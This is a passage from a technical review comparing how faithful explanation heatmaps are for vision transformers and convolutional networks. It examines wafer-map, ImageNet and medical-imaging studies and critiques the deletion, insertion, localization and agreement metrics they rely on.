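Training seems a better explanation, though nobody has tested it directly. A training bird with missing parts could belong to several species, so the networks learned to become less sure of a species as its parts disappeared. On ImageNet, the correct answer stayed the same when a patch was missing, so fine-tuning taught the networks to ignore the gap. ViT-B/16 was already better at this than ResNet-50, and its remaining reactions to single missing patches may be too irregular for a heatmap to predict.

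The choice of regions may also matter. All five bird parts help to identify the species, but many of the 16 patches in a photograph contain only background. The rank correlation gives the order of these background patches as much weight as the order of the others, even if none of the background patches affects the prediction.

You's results for a newer transformer, DINOv2 ViT-g/14, give some support to this idea. The network has about a billion parameters, and You's test removed outlined object parts from 238 photographs. Integrated gradients reached a rank correlation of 0.21 to 0.22, compared with 0.125 for ViT-B/16 on square patches. The network, the pictures and the regions all differed between the two tests, so this is only a hint that transformers do better when the regions are meaningful.

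## A test on semiconductor wafer maps whose result reverses with the fill value

On ImageNet photographs, ViT-B/16 had less correct heatmaps than VGG-16 or ResNet-50. Jia and colleagues found nearly the opposite in May 2026 on semiconductor wafer maps. A small vision transformer got by far the best deletion and insertion scores of four networks, although it was the least accurate of them. When the researchers repeated the deletion test, replacing deleted pixels with blur instead of zeros, the transformer dropped to third place. They attribute the result to how well each explanation method suits its network, and don't conclude that transformers are easier to explain in general.

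### The native-readout hypothesis

Their native-readout hypothesis holds that the closer a method is to the operations a network uses to reach its decision, the more faithful its heatmaps can be. They judge closeness by how direct the method is and how small a region it can score separately. Rollout is more direct than Grad-CAM because it reads attention weights the network already computes, while Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients.

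The hypothesis led them to five predictions:

- Methods that read the network's own operations get better deletion and insertion scores.
- The ranking by faithfulness doesn't follow the ranking by accuracy.
- The ranking stays the same when the networks are trained again.
- A method that ignores the inside of the network, such as RISE, makes the differences much smaller.
- Hierarchical transformers suit Grad-CAM, because they keep a spatial map to the end as convolutional networks do.

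Whether rollout is more direct than Grad-CAM is debatable. A standard ResNet18 ends in the same way as ResNet-50, so the average gradient in Grad-CAM's formula is the weight $w_k^c$ divided by the number of positions. Grad-CAM on the last feature maps therefore gives the class activation map of Zhou and colleagues, except that Grad-CAM scales it by a constant and discards negative values. This ties Grad-CAM closely to the class score, while rollout has no such link. One could therefore use the same hypothesis to predict that Grad-CAM on a ResNet would do better.

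### Four networks on wafer maps

A wafer map shows which chips, or dies, on a silicon wafer work and which have failed. The failures often form patterns, such as a scratch or a ring along the edge, that help engineers find the fault in production. The dataset, WM-811K, has about 172,000 labelled maps in nine classes: eight defect patterns and "none". The networks received the maps as single-channel images of 64 by 64 pixels, with the background outside the wafer set to zero.

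Jia and colleagues trained each of the four networks from scratch three times. ViT-Tiny, a global-attention transformer, used patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so rollout gave a heatmap of 16 by 16 cells. They used Grad-CAM for Swin-Tiny and the two convolutional networks. The convolutional networks were DenseNet121, whose layers reuse the outputs of earlier layers, and a ResNet18 with CBAM, a set of added modules that reweight its channels and positions.

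The study scored 198 test maps per trained network, 22 from each class, or 594 per design. Removed pixels became zero, and insertion started from an all-zero image. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average accuracy across the nine classes, each weighted equally.

| Network and method | Balanced accuracy | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.480 |
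| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.511 |

The result was stable across training runs. ViT-Tiny's deletion score ranged from 0.188 to 0.223, and no other network scored below 0.413 in any run. ViT-Tiny also had the lowest deletion score in eight of the nine classes. The exception was wafers on which nearly every die had failed, where no small region matters much more than the rest.

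ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy doesn't explain the gap in any simple way, because the gap persists on 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly. ViT-Tiny scored 0.216 on those maps, and the others scored 0.452 to 0.554. Jia and colleagues say this rules out accuracy as a cause. That goes a little too far, because a weaker classifier might rely on a few obvious spots even when it is right, which would make its predictions easier to destroy.

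### Grad-CAM against random removal

The supplement includes a random-heatmap control, using one trained network of each design. It also includes ViT-Tiny with Grad-CAM instead of rollout.

| Network and method | Deletion: heatmap | Deletion: random | Insertion: heatmap | Insertion: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.689 | 0.480 |
| ViT-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.480 | 0.488 | 0.480 |
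| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.531 | 0.492 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.494 |

The random deletion scores of the four networks are very close, from 0.475 to 0.508, so differences in how well they tolerate scattered zeros can't explain ViT-Tiny's lead. This makes the comparison better than most that use deletion scores. The control is imperfect because it removes single scattered pixels while the heatmaps remove connected regions, and Balasubramanian and Feizi found that this difference alone can matter a lot. Removing random patches would have been a closer match.

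Rollout does much better than random removal on both scores, while every result for the three sets of Grad-CAM heatmaps is within 0.04 of random. The main comparison therefore shows that Grad-CAM failed on these networks, but not how well another method could explain them.

One likely reason is the size of the grid. Swin-Tiny's last grid has 2 by 2 cells for a 64-by-64-pixel image, and standard versions of ResNet18 and DenseNet121 shrink the image by the same factor. A Grad-CAM heatmap from such a grid contains four numbers, stretched over 4,096 pixels. It can show how the four quarters of the wafer rank, but not the shape of a ring or a scratch.

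ResNet18's Grad-CAM heatmaps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes, and DenseNet121's usually showed one in a lower corner. Jia and colleagues checked that the gradients weren't zero and that keeping negative values didn't materially change the ranking. They attribute this pattern to the gradient signal and the filters each network had learned. The coarse grid can explain why the blobs have no detail, but not why they stay in the same corner.

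Removing pixels from that corner also changes little, because a wafer is round and the corners of the image are background that is already zero. If the wafer fills the frame, each corner makes up about 5% of the image. When a heatmap is hottest in the corner, much of the start of the deletion test therefore replaces zeros with zeros. Removing the top 5% of pixels lowered ResNet18's probability by only 0.03, compared with 0.36 for ViT-Tiny with rollout.

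DenseNet121 responded to the defects, but Grad-CAM did not always show this. On one wafer with a cluster of failures in the middle, Grad-CAM marked the lower left corner, while occlusion, which measures how covering each region changes the network's output, marked the middle.

Jia and colleagues also measured how similar a heatmap stays after small rotations, shifts and added noise. DenseNet121 averaged 0.891 and ViT-Tiny 0.845, where 1 means no change. They point out that a stable heatmap may just be ignoring the image, since a blob that never moves also scores well.

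### The transformer with Grad-CAM

ViT-Tiny scores 0.492 with Grad-CAM, which is close to random. Jia and colleagues take this as evidence that its advantage comes from rollout, not from the transformer or its small patches. They got 0.367 using the attention weights of the last layer alone. From these scores they estimate that about 42% of the gap between rollout and convolutional Grad-CAM comes from reading attention instead of gradients, and another 52% from combining the layers.

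The 42% may come from blank heatmaps. Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to "the last Transformer encoder layer" of a network that classifies from the class token. If they used that layer's output, the gradients at the patch tokens were all zero because of how the network classifies. *cam visualization*, a documentation page for the image-classification library MMPretrain, warns against this choice. Their printed example for ViT-Tiny is blank, which they describe as expected for a network that isn't convolutional, but Grad-CAM can work on a ViT with a different target.

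If the ablation scored blank heatmaps, it removed pixels in an arbitrary order, which almost guaranteed a score near random. That score would then not be evidence about gradients. The comparison between full rollout and last-layer attention doesn't have this problem, since both use the same network and the same 16 by 16 grid. Combining the layers clearly helped on these wafers.

No experiment isolated the effect of resolution. Jia and colleagues suggest using a ViT with 8-pixel patches to match the convolutional networks, but on 64-pixel images that would still give 64 cells, far more than Swin-Tiny's four. A simpler test would average each rollout heatmap down to 2 by 2 cells and score it again. If rollout then did no better than Grad-CAM, resolution would explain most of the gap.

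### RISE on all four networks

The most useful experiment for comparing the networks applied RISE to all of them with the same 4,000 masks. The scores come from one training run per network.

| Network | Deletion with RISE | Insertion with RISE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with CBAM | 0.091 | 0.858 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.093 | 0.818 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.096 | 0.823 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.130 | 0.823 |

The transformer's large lead disappears. ResNet18 is slightly ahead on both scores, but with only one run each, the difference is too small to mean much. Jia and colleagues had predicted that the scores would move closer together, and they conclude that the original gap came from the explanation methods.

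RISE also did much better than rollout on ViT-Tiny itself, lowering the deletion score from 0.221 to 0.093. Reading the network's own attention was therefore not the best way to explain it, even in the setting that most favoured rollout. Jia and colleagues accept this and call native readout a principle of compatibility that doesn't guarantee the best result. ResNet18 with RISE would give a factory higher accuracy and better heatmap scores than ViT-Tiny with rollout, but would need 4,000 network runs per wafer instead of one. RISE's masks start from an 8 by 8 grid, so a heatmap evidently doesn't need 4-pixel detail to score well on this test.

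However, RISE has an advantage in this test because Petsiuk and colleagues designed its masks to dim pixels down to zero, and the deletion test also sets pixels to zero. If a network responds oddly to zeroed pixels, RISE's heatmap reflects that response and gets a better score for it. The low scores may therefore overstate how well RISE explains predictions for intact wafers. This match between method and test might also push every network close to its lowest possible score, which would hide real differences between the networks.

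Scoring the same RISE heatmaps with another fill value would have helped check this, but Jia and colleagues changed the fill value only for rollout and Grad-CAM.

### Blur instead of zeros

For that test, they filled the removed pixels from a copy of the image smoothed with a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. They used the same heatmaps and networks as before.

| Network and method | Deletion with blur | Deletion with zeros |
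|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.559 | 0.486 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.681 | 0.544 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.693 | 0.221 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.700 | 0.440 |

When the removed regions are blurred, ResNet18 moves into first place and ViT-Tiny nearly ties with Swin-Tiny for last. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring hurts rollout's score because rollout marks small, compact spots. Blurring such a spot spreads values from nearby failed dies into it, which may leave enough of the defect for the network to recognise. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided blur in deletion tests for a similar reason.

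ResNet18 may rank first under blur because it loses confidence quickly whichever parts of a wafer are blurred. That seems more likely than its heatmaps being the most faithful, since the same heatmaps, with the same blob in the same corner, did about as well as random removal when the fill was zeros. A random-heatmap control with blur could confirm this, but the published control uses only zeros. Without a blur control, we can't tell whether rollout is still better than random under blur, or how much of the new ranking comes from the heatmaps.

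Jia and colleagues prefer zeros for wafer maps because zero already means there is no die. They acknowledge that real wafers don't have holes in the middle, so the altered maps are unlike anything in the training data. Turning failed dies into working ones instead would remove the defect and leave an ordinary-looking wafer, much as Hesse and colleagues removed a bird's beak and rendered what was behind it. This would test only the parts of a heatmap that cover failed dies, but those are the parts an engineer cares about.

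A realistic fill may not solve the problem, though. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) describes a similar approach for medical images, which replaces removed pixels with the average value from healthy training images. The study also used two simpler fills, and its results varied with the fill. The researchers saw no clear criterion for choosing one and concluded that removal tests did not meaningfully measure heatmap quality for their images.

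### Photographs of defective products

Jia and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on MVTec AD, a collection of 5,354 photographs of products and materials such as carpet, leather and transistors. The networks classified each item as good or defective. This time all four started from ImageNet weights, and the researchers trained each only once. They scored heatmaps for 200 defective items, again using zero as the fill value.

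The dataset includes hand-drawn outlines of the defects, so the study could also measure the overlap between each defect and the hottest half of the heatmap. This overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

| Network | Deletion: own method | Deletion: RISE | Insertion: own method | Insertion: RISE | Overlap: own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with CBAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 | 0.133 |
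| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.244 |

"Own method" again means rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the rest. ViT-Tiny now has the worst deletion score, but its heatmaps overlap best with the real defects. Jia and colleagues therefore warn against treating localization as a measure of faithfulness. The overlap scores are low partly because each heatmap marks half the image. If the defect covers a tenth of the image, even a perfect heatmap scores only 0.2.

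The deletion scores are a doubtful measure of faithfulness here. DenseNet121 scored 0.938 with RISE, which means that its probability averaged about 94% while the image was being blacked out. With finer masks, ViT-Tiny reached 0.989 on a sample of 50 images. A network trained to find defects may classify a black patch as a defect, so blacking out one defect could add another. This can't happen with every shape of black area, since ResNet18 scored 0.413 with Grad-CAM.

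It would also explain why RISE did so badly on these images. If a network classifies most of the masked copies as defective, nearly every mask gets the same weight, and the average contains little information about which regions matter. Jia and colleagues instead suggest that the pretrained networks had learned very different features. They ruled out the coarse mask grid as the cause because finer grids didn't help consistently. They didn't test another fill value or a random-heatmap control on this dataset.

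The deletion and insertion scores also rank the networks differently. ResNet18 with Grad-CAM has the best deletion score and the worst insertion score of the four, and ViT-Tiny does the same among the RISE results. A network whose prediction is easily disrupted would produce this pattern regardless of the quality of its heatmap.

If the deletion scores are still informative, several things could explain why the ranking changed between the two datasets. Jia and colleagues mention the pretraining, the different kind of defect and ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy, 87% against 92 to 94% for the others. Image size may also matter. The photographs measured 256 by 256 pixels, and a network that reduced a wafer map to 2 by 2 cells would reduce a photograph to 8 by 8. Grad-CAM would then have 64 cells instead of four, enough to mark a small defect.

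## Thirteen methods on eight networks

The bird test and the ImageNet test each included only one transformer, ViT-B/16, and the main wafer comparison used different explanation methods for different networks. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a broader benchmark of thirteen methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers. They wanted to know whether the methods that work best on convolutional networks also work best on transformers. Eleven of the methods ran on all eight networks, so the benchmark's tables also contain evidence on which kind of network has more faithful heatmaps, although the researchers didn't ask that question.

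### Networks, methods and scores

The test uses 1,000 validation photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that includes exact object outlines. The networks use public weights from timm, a library of trained image models. ResNet-50 is the only convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is the only standard global-attention transformer. Swin-B and PVT-v2-B2 are hierarchical transformers. MaxViT-S combines attention within small blocks with attention across a sparse grid that spans the picture. MobileViT-v2 mixes convolution and attention. EfficientViT-B1 and B2 use linear attention, which omits the softmax and requires less computation.

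Three of the methods are new here. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the picture, VarGrad takes their variance, and GradientSHAP is a randomised variant of integrated gradients. The researchers ran Rollout and AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16. Before scoring each heatmap, they took its absolute value and rescaled it from 0 to 1.

They computed the scores with Quantus, a software toolkit for testing explanations. Five of them matter here:

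- **Faithfulness correlation**, which comes from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), removes random sets of 224 pixels. It measures how well the average heatmap value of each set correlates with the effect of removing it.
- **Faithfulness estimate** removes pixels in groups of 448 and correlates the drops in class probability with the heatmap's scores.
- **The pointing game** counts how often the hottest pixel lies inside a box around the object.
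- **Energy inside the mask** is the share of the heatmap's total value that lies within the object's exact outline.
- **Max-sensitivity** is the largest change in the heatmap when a little noise is added to the picture, here over three noisy copies. Lower means more stable.

Only the first two measure faithfulness, and both need a fill value. Quantus uses black by default, and Nishankar and colleagues don't mention using another value.

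### Two weak measures of faithfulness

Faithfulness correlation runs from −1 to 1, but every average in the study lies between −0.072 and 0.085. The researchers ranked the eleven shared methods on each network and applied a Friedman test to check whether any method did consistently better than the others. This test gives the probability of rankings at least this consistent if the methods were all equally good. For faithfulness correlation that probability was 0.57, so the score doesn't distinguish between the methods.

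That result alone doesn't prove that the score is mostly noise, because even a perfect score would give inconsistent rankings if every network had a different best method. But the settings make noise very likely. A picture has 50,176 pixels, and each removal affects fewer than one in 200 of them, scattered at random. Any two such sets cover the picture almost equally, so their average heatmap values barely differ. If a heatmap were 1 on half the picture and 0 on the other half, the average over a random set would typically be within about 0.03 of 0.5.

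Each picture's correlation also comes from only 20 removals, compared with Quantus's default of 100. With 20 removals, correlations would vary between pictures with a standard deviation of about 0.23 even if the heatmaps were unrelated to the network. Nishankar and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) changes the Quantus test to remove patches instead of scattered pixels. This makes the sets differ more, but the paper acknowledges that the scores then depend on the choice of patches.

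The faithfulness estimate separates the methods somewhat better. Its Friedman test gave a p-value of 0.011. Because the researchers ran five such tests, they multiplied this by five, which gives 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They call the result inconclusive.

Some of its values are also hard to believe. On MaxViT-S, the plain gradient gets 0.307, the highest estimate in the study, and SmoothGrad gets −0.328, the lowest. A negative estimate means that removing highly scored pixels tends to lower the probability less than removing the others. Yet SmoothGrad only averages the same kind of gradient over noisy copies of the image, and it puts a larger share of its total score on the object than the plain gradient does. The shape of the removed groups may matter here, since 448 scattered specks damage a picture differently from a compact spot of the same area.

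### Boxes and outlines

On the pointing game, Grad-CAM gets a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2. ImageNet objects tend to be large and central, which makes high scores easier to get. Their bounding boxes cover 59% of the picture on average, and randomly chosen points scored 0.61. A method that always pointed at the middle would presumably do better than random points, without using any information from the network.

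The plain gradient's score of 0.65 on ViT-B/16 is therefore close to chance, although it looks reasonable compared with ResNet-50's 0.82. The box also includes background in its corners, and the score depends only on the heatmap's peak.

Energy inside the mask is a stricter measure, on which a random heatmap scores 0.18. Grad-CAM's three perfect scores drop to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, so 40% to 49% of each heatmap's total lies outside the object. No method scores above 0.60 on any network. VarGrad looked weaker than Grad-CAM on most of the transformers, but on this measure it matches or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

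Nishankar and colleagues suggest relying more on localization because faithfulness correlation works so poorly. But localization measures plausibility, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

### Grad-CAM on linear attention

Grad-CAM's pointing score falls to 0.70 on EfficientViT-B1 and 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which is below the floor. Its energy inside the mask falls to 0.39 and 0.27. In the example images, the heatmaps highlight corners and background.

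Ordinary attention computes a separate set of softmax weights for every token. Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product of two simpler functions, so the output for token $i$ becomes

$$O_i=\frac{\phi(q_i)^{\top}\sum_j\phi(k_j)\,v_j^{\top}}{\phi(q_i)^{\top}\sum_j\phi(k_j)} .$$

The sums over $j$ don't depend on $i$, so the network computes them once and uses the same summary of the picture for every token. This saves a lot of computation but also tends to make the tokens more alike. Over 20 pictures, feature strength in EfficientViT's last grid varied about half as much between positions as in Swin's (0.29 against 0.56, as a fraction of the average).

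Grad-CAM assumes that each cell in the last grid represents its own part of the picture. EfficientViT has the same 7 by 7 grid as Swin, but if each cell contains information from the whole picture, a peak in the grid may not mark where the evidence came from. This mixing can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-B/16 does it too and Grad-CAM scores 0.93 there. The flatter features may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this by changing them.

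It is also unclear whether these heatmaps are less faithful or only less plausible. Grad-CAM's faithfulness estimate is 0.149 on EfficientViT-B1 and 0.114 on B2, higher than on any other transformer in the study. The estimate is only 0.052 on Swin-B, where Grad-CAM's pointing score is perfect. The estimate is too unreliable to show that the odd-looking heatmaps are correct, but it doesn't reflect the failure seen in the localization scores.

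### Grad-CAM++ on global attention

Grad-CAM++ instead fails on ViT-B/16. Its pointing score drops from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on ViT-B/16, where ordinary Grad-CAM still scores 0.93. The max-sensitivity of Grad-CAM++ rises from 0.19 to 17.18, so a little noise can change the heatmap completely.

Grad-CAM averages the gradients of a feature map over all positions. Grad-CAM++ first gives each position a weight,

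$$\alpha=\frac{D_2}{2D_2+S\,D_3},$$

where $D_2$ and $D_3$ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to the feature map's value at that position, and $S$ is the sum of all values in the map. The formula assumes that the class score is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps, as in ResNet-50. In ViT-B/16 the score comes from the class token instead, and the two terms in the denominator can nearly cancel.

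Suppose $D_2$ is 0.010 and $S\,D_3$ is −0.019. The denominator is then 0.001 and the weight is 10. If noise changes $S\,D_3$ to −0.021, the denominator becomes −0.001 and the weight becomes −10.

Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens mainly with global attention, where every token affects the class score through the same softmax. With local attention, fewer terms interact and the denominator stays away from zero. The scores fit this account. On Swin-B and PVT-v2, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are about equally stable. In a separate run on 100 pictures, the median sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, with a worst case of 523. On MaxViT-S, which also connects distant regions, Grad-CAM++ gave a blank heatmap for 78 of the 100.

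They don't report the denominators, so the explanation remains an inference. The softmax also can't be essential, because Grad-CAM++ gave 16 blank heatmaps and one extreme value on EfficientViT-B1, which has global linear attention without a softmax. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) had already found the formula numerically unstable and shown that the method gives nearly the same results as a much simpler one, Grad-CAM with the negative gradients left out.

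### How far method rankings carry over

To measure whether method rankings transfer between networks, Nishankar and colleagues correlated the rankings for every pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. A method's success on ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another network.

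These rankings come from the pointing game, so they concern plausibility. Correlations between ResNet-50 and the seven transformers, calculated from the published faithfulness estimates, also vary widely, from 0.58 for EfficientViT-B1 to −0.31 for MobileViT-v2.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that rankings depend on the network. It tested eleven methods on ResNet-50 and two transformers. One of the methods, guided backpropagation, changes how gradients pass through ReLU, a step that sets negative values to zero. ViT-Base uses a smoother function instead of ReLU, so guided backpropagation becomes the same as the plain gradient and gets exactly the same insertion and deletion scores.

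Their ImageNet results for the other methods transfer better than this conclusion suggests. The rankings on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, calculated from the published averages, have a correlation of 0.86 for insertion and 0.41 for deletion, so how well rankings transfer evidently depends on the score.

An earlier and larger benchmark gave more optimistic results. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 methods using 20 scores and found that the methods' rankings usually carried over between ResNet-50, EfficientNet (another convolutional network) and DeiT. The main exceptions were relevance propagation and the Grad-CAM family, which fits the failures that Nishankar and colleagues found. The benchmark included no image network with linear or windowed attention, so its conclusion may not extend to newer transformers.

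### ResNet-50 against ViT-B/16

The same tables allow a comparison that Nishankar and colleagues don't make. In this table, "est." is the faithfulness estimate, "point." is the pointing game and "energy" is the energy inside the mask. They computed energy for only six of the methods.

| Method | Est.: ResNet-50 | Est.: ViT-B/16 | Point.: ResNet-50 | Point.: ViT-B/16 | Energy: ResNet-50 | Energy: ViT-B/16 |
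|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.138 | −0.050 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.035 | 0.016 | 0.92 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Input times gradient | −0.001 | −0.083 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.107 | −0.034 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| VarGrad | 0.082 | −0.039 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.92 | 0.70 | – | – |
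| Grad-CAM | 0.229 | 0.013 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Occlusion | 0.160 | 0.079 | 0.95 | 0.76 | – | – |
| RISE | 0.170 | 0.089 | 0.82 | 0.73 | – | – |
| LIME | 0.015 | −0.051 | 0.94 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Attention rollout | – | −0.120 | – | 0.64 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | – | −0.025 | – | 0.83 | – | – |

ResNet-50 scores higher than ViT-B/16 with all eleven shared methods on the estimate and the pointing game, and with all six on energy. The methods designed for transformers don't bring ViT-B/16 up to ResNet-50's level. Rollout has the lowest estimate of any method on ViT-B/16, and AttnLRP is also below zero. ResNet-50 still scores higher when each network is paired with its best method, reaching 0.229 with Grad-CAM, compared with 0.089 for ViT-B/16 with RISE.

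Rollout's last place may be due more to the score than to rollout itself. Klein and colleagues found that results for attention methods varied the most from score to score. On images, rollout ranked anywhere from second place to last place among 17 methods, depending on which of eleven faithfulness scores was used.

The gap also doesn't extend to transformers in general. The next table shows averages of the published scores, taken over the eleven shared methods for the estimate and the pointing game, and over the six available methods for energy.

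| Network | Estimate, average | Estimate, best method | Pointing game, average | Energy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.104 | 0.229 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.002 | 0.089 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 0.017 | 0.159 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | −0.001 | 0.228 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| MaxViT-S | −0.011 | 0.307 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.024 | 0.134 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.117 | 0.243 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
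| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.076 | 0.156 | 0.78 | 0.39 |

EfficientViT-B1 and MaxViT-S both have a higher best estimate than ResNet-50, and EfficientViT-B1 also has a slightly higher average estimate. MobileViT-v2 matches ResNet-50 on the two localization scores. The study includes only one convolutional network, so we can't tell whether ConvNeXt or VGG-16 would score like ResNet-50.

The eleven wins out of eleven aren't independent results, because all of them come from the same two trained networks and six of the methods are variations on input gradients. The researchers matched the networks only roughly by size class (ViT-B/16 is more than three times the size of ResNet-50) and didn't match the training recipes. They say the design can't separate architecture from capacity.

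Taking absolute values is also a problem for the faithfulness estimates because it discards the sign of every score. Signs matter more on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 when single patches of photographs are missing. This could explain part of the gap for integrated gradients, but not for Grad-CAM or rollout, whose heatmaps have no negative values.

Removal tolerance could affect all the methods. Each group of 448 pixels is less than 1% of the picture. If blacking out so little hardly changes ViT-B/16's prediction, the order of the drops is partly random and every heatmap gets an estimate near zero. The average for ViT-B/16 is −0.002, which fits this explanation. Repeating the test with larger groups and several fill values would help check it.

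The pointing and energy scores avoid this problem because they don't depend on removal, but ResNet-50 may do better on them just because it relies more on the object.

The study used one random seed. How a method is implemented can also greatly affect its results. Grad-CAM's average sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main run but 0.27 when the researchers used their own simpler code on 100 pictures.

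Some of the published averages also seem to come from fewer than the stated 1,000 pictures. All 33 pointing scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are even hundredths, such as 0.62 and 0.88. Scores averaged over 50 pictures can only be even hundredths, whereas about half of those averaged over 1,000 should round to odd hundredths. The columns for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 don't have this pattern, so the comparisons with the newer transformers are more doubtful.

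*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check, using different software and up to 5,000 ImageNet pictures. In its full results, ViT-Base scores worse than ResNet-50 on deletion with ten of the eleven methods but better on insertion with seven. The same pattern would appear if ViT-Base tolerated the removal of parts of a picture better than ResNet-50 does.

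The study has no random-heatmap control, but it includes a deliberately poor method that integrates gradients along random directions. Compared with this method, integrated gradients improve the insertion score by 0.171 on ResNet-50 and 0.164 on ViT-Base, and the deletion score by 0.027 and 0.026, so the gains are nearly the same on both networks. SmoothGrad improves insertion over the same poor method by 0.415 on ResNet-50 and only 0.166 on ViT-Base, but it improves deletion only on ViT-Base.

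## Comparisons on medical images

Radiologists want to see where a network found a tumour, so the claim that transformers are inherently interpretable matters especially in medicine. Most studies on medical images check whether heatmaps look right to a doctor. Only a few test faithfulness by removing parts of the image, and nearly all of those test only transformers.

### A higher agreement score for transformers

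Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026) report in *Is our attention misplaced?* that transformers produced clearly better heatmaps than convolutional networks. They trained a ResNet50 and a base-size ViT to detect disease in mammograms and in chest X-rays from Vietnam (the VinDr-CXR collection), then compared the heatmaps with regions that radiologists had marked.

| Pictures | Accuracy: ResNet50 | Accuracy: ViT | Agreement: ResNet50 | Agreement: ViT |
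|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 70.4% | 77.4% | 88.07% | 94.72% |
| Mammograms | 90.26% | 95.53% | 94.85% | 96.96% |

Agreement was the share of pixels that had the same value in the radiologists' mask and in a mask made from each heatmap with a cut-off of 0.5. Pixels that neither mask marks count as agreement, and they make up most of these images.

Suppose a lesion covers 5% of a picture. The table compares this score with overlap (shared area divided by total area).

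| What the heatmap marks | Agreement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the lesion | 100% | 1 |
| Nothing | 95% | 0 |
| The lesion and an equal area elsewhere | 95% | 0.5 |
| An equal area elsewhere, but not the lesion | 90% | 0 |
| The lesion and three times its area elsewhere | 85% | 0.25 |

A blank heatmap gets a higher agreement score than one that finds the lesion but marks too much around it.

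Healthy images inflate the score further. Radiologists presumably marked no regions on them, so a blank heatmap would get a perfect score on these images. The published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that about a third of the test X-rays showed disease. A blank heatmap would then score higher than the transformer's 94.72% unless the marked regions covered more than about 16% of the average diseased X-ray. For the mammograms, that threshold is about 6%.

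The transformer may have scored higher just because its heatmaps marked fewer pixels. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many pixels each network's heatmaps marked, or the overlap. On the X-rays, the transformer missed 39% of the diseased cases, compared with 21% for ResNet50, so its higher agreement doesn't mean it was better at finding disease.

The explanation methods and the training also differed. ResNet50's heatmaps came from occlusion with a grey square, and combined regions that supported the correct answer with regions that counted against it, while the transformer's came from attention rollout. In training, ResNet50 kept its ImageNet features frozen and learned only a new final classifier, while the transformer first learned to reconstruct medical images with 75% of each picture hidden. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the difference in training and defend it as normal practice for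 each kind of network. Even with a better agreement score, the experiment couldn't show whether the architecture, the training or the explanation method made the difference.

### Plausible heatmaps and shortcuts

Agreement with radiologists measures how plausible a heatmap is. A network might recognise diseased X-rays by a label that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner, much as the older classifier recognised horses by a source tag. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the label and agree poorly with the regions radiologists marked.

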